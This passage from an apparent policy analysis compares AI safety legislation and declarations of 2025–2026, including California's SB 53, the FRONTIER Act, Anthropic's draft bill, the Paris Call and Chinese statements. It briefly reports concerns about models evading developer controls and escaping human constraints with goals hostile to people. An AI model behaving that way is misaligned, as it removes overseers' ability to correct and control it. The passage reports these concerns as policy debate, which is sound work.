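| Can the law keep a model off the market? | Yes | No | No | Yes |
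| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days |
| Highest penalty | 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of turnover or €15 million |

The penalties in the American proposals shrank considerably before becoming law. Under SB 1047, the developer of even the smallest covered model could have faced a fine of up to $10 million for a first violation. Under SB 53, the maximum for one violation is $1 million. For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, that is 0.005% of revenue, while the European maximum would be 3%, or $600 million.

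### Federal bills and a voluntary accord

The state laws may not last. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and several bills in Congress would override them.

In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, circulated a draft that would block state AI laws for three years. One safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The draft would also write existing federal programmes into law (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, Nextgov, 2026). A separate House bill would require developers to report their models' dangerous capabilities (PYMNTS, *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*,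 2026).

On 23 July Obernolte introduced the part of the draft about frontier models as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). It would impose duties that grow with the size of the developer. These include risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Its audit requirements would go further than those in either state law.

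Anthropic then circulated its own bill, which Politico obtained and published on 16 October. Under the bill, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026) and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) both give these figures. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Outside evaluators, whom the companies could pay, would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department about an imminent risk.

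California's SB 53 requires companies to plan for a risk of 50 casualties. Anthropic's draft uses the same numbers, but would require the government to prove that such a risk is imminent before it could act. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would decide "without deference" to the department or the evaluators and would have to weigh the harm that blocking a model would do to its developer and users.

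In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) also objects that evaluators would not need a licence and that the department could never set standards for evaluators or models. The draft would override the laws of California, New York and Illinois, and stop state courts and legislatures from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode argued that this could make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is today.

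His argument depends on how likely a state court is to block a model under existing law, which none has done. The draft would create a new federal power, so it would partly meet the eighth demand while closing other routes to the same end. Hashim says the draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, containment failures and automated AI research. An Anthropic spokesperson called the proposals "sensible policies" that the company had advocated since June. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company said it would revise the wording on state laws after the criticism. Neither Anthropic's draft nor the FRONTIER Act had become law by early December.

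The federal government did obtain another set of voluntary promises. On 29 September, Trump and the heads or senior executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The companies agreed to adopt internal controls, hire an independent auditor to check that they work, and have a board committee review the results. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the text also says it may "over time" make sense to turn these steps into law. Trump also planned a board of about ten people to oversee the accord.

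This agreement resembles the White House commitments of July 2023 more than any federal policy in between. The promise of an outside auditor is an improvement, though each company hires its own. Three years after Biden's first agreement with the industry, federal policy on the largest developers again consisted of voluntary commitments signed by the companies.

### The statements of late 2026

Other governments also returned to the subject. France, which had hosted the summit of February 2025, organised the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies as signatories. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) has a later list, which adds Britain, Japan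 and Sierra Leone but omits one company, Sakana AI, without explanation.

The wording is the most direct of any international declaration so far. The signatories commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models, covering both misuse and "risks arising from growing autonomy or model misalignment, including loss of control". The Bletchley Declaration referred to "unintended issues of control". Developers also promise mechanisms to shut down their models, including during training and internal use. The eighth demand was for officials to control such mechanisms, but under this declaration the companies control them.

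The declaration heavily qualifies its commitment to independent evaluation. Developers will support it "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and, later in the same sentence, "as appropriate". The declaration sets no deadlines and no shared limits on risk, and the French group CeSIA complained that it lacked teeth, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. The Bletchley text was vaguer, but 28 countries backed it, including the United States and China.

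On 3 November an official of China's National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, said that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for a model's whole life cycle. Companies would have to disclose risks, vulnerabilities and incidents, but would get transition periods and regulatory sandboxes in which to experiment, according to Phoenix's *中国给AI装上“安全阀”* (2026). The agency had already promised in July to speed up the same legislation, as IT Home's *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (2026) reported, and China still had no national AI law when Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) covered the November announcement.

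The wording that attracted the most attention abroad appeared in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance"), Qing Yuan (2026) wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. Qing Yuan added that during an intelligence explosion, AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect, and might even threaten human survival.

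This describes misalignment without using the word, and it comes closer to the first demand than any government text of 2023. But it is one sentence in a long paragraph on deepfakes, attacks on power grids and autonomous weapons. The remedies are much milder than the warning. The essay calls for keeping AI under human control, but suggests that countries first cooperate on less sensitive subjects like climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. It criticises export controls and does not propose slowing AI development.

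*Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, considers the journal's language on existential risk the strongest to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The post also cautions that some readers may take it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. Chinese standards officials had already covered loss of control in a safety framework published in September 2025. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported that policymakers had been preparing for some of the risks that Anthropic's researchers were warning about.

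On 20 November, a day after meeting Xi Jinping, Trump said they had agreed to do "some joint guardrails" on AI. China's short account of the meeting adds little detail, so for now the guardrails have only been mentioned.

At a summit on AI safety in Barbados on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged countries to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). The next day he told the Security Council that this meant common baselines for frontier systems and common methods of evaluating them (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026).

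The UN has acted on the advice of the body that Secretary-General António Guterres appointed in 2023 and set up a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue between governments, so part of the work of 2023 lasted. But Guterres cannot oblige any country to negotiate, and the Barbados summit's call to action asked mainly for investment in poorer countries' AI capacity.

### Retreat, or a move into law

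Kraus thinks governments retreated, which explains the revoked order, the new names, the agenda in Paris and New Delhi, the missing British bill and the withdrawal of the liability directive. He attributes the change largely to the Trump administration, but also to competition with China, lobbying and growing evidence that AI is profitable. France turned against binding rules a year before Trump's election, so the retreat was under way soon after the declarations.

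The dates support the opposite reading, that concern moved from declarations into law. The EU published its code in July 2025, Newsom signed SB 53 in September and Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December, all in the year when summits and G7 leaders said the least about risk. South Korea's AI law, which also places safety duties on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, took effect the next month. Kraus mentions state laws and the Korean act but regards risk-reducing policies as increasingly the exception. He was writing in August 2025, before either American governor had signed.

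The governments that have passed AI safety laws are not the ones that did most to put catastrophic risk on the agenda in 2023. Those were the White House and the British government, and neither has passed a law on it. The EU had been working on its Act since before ChatGPT, and the American laws came from two states that had no seat at Bletchley. California passed SB 53 only after dropping two parts of the bill Newsom vetoed, the audits and the power to keep a dangerous model off the market.

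Neither explains the revival of late 2026 well. Whittlestone had suggested that a high-profile AI failure might bring politicians back to the subject, and had advised advocates to have proposals ready. Something close to this happened after the summer's break-ins, though more capable models and warnings from AI company employees arrived in the same months and probably contributed. The new declarations have not yet produced any duties. The existing duties come from the laws of 2024 and 2025, and the American ones would disappear if Congress passed either the FRONTIER Act or Anthropic's draft. The FRONTIER Act would replace them with national audits and reporting rules, while Anthropic's draft would put less in their place and leave any strengthening to a future Congress.
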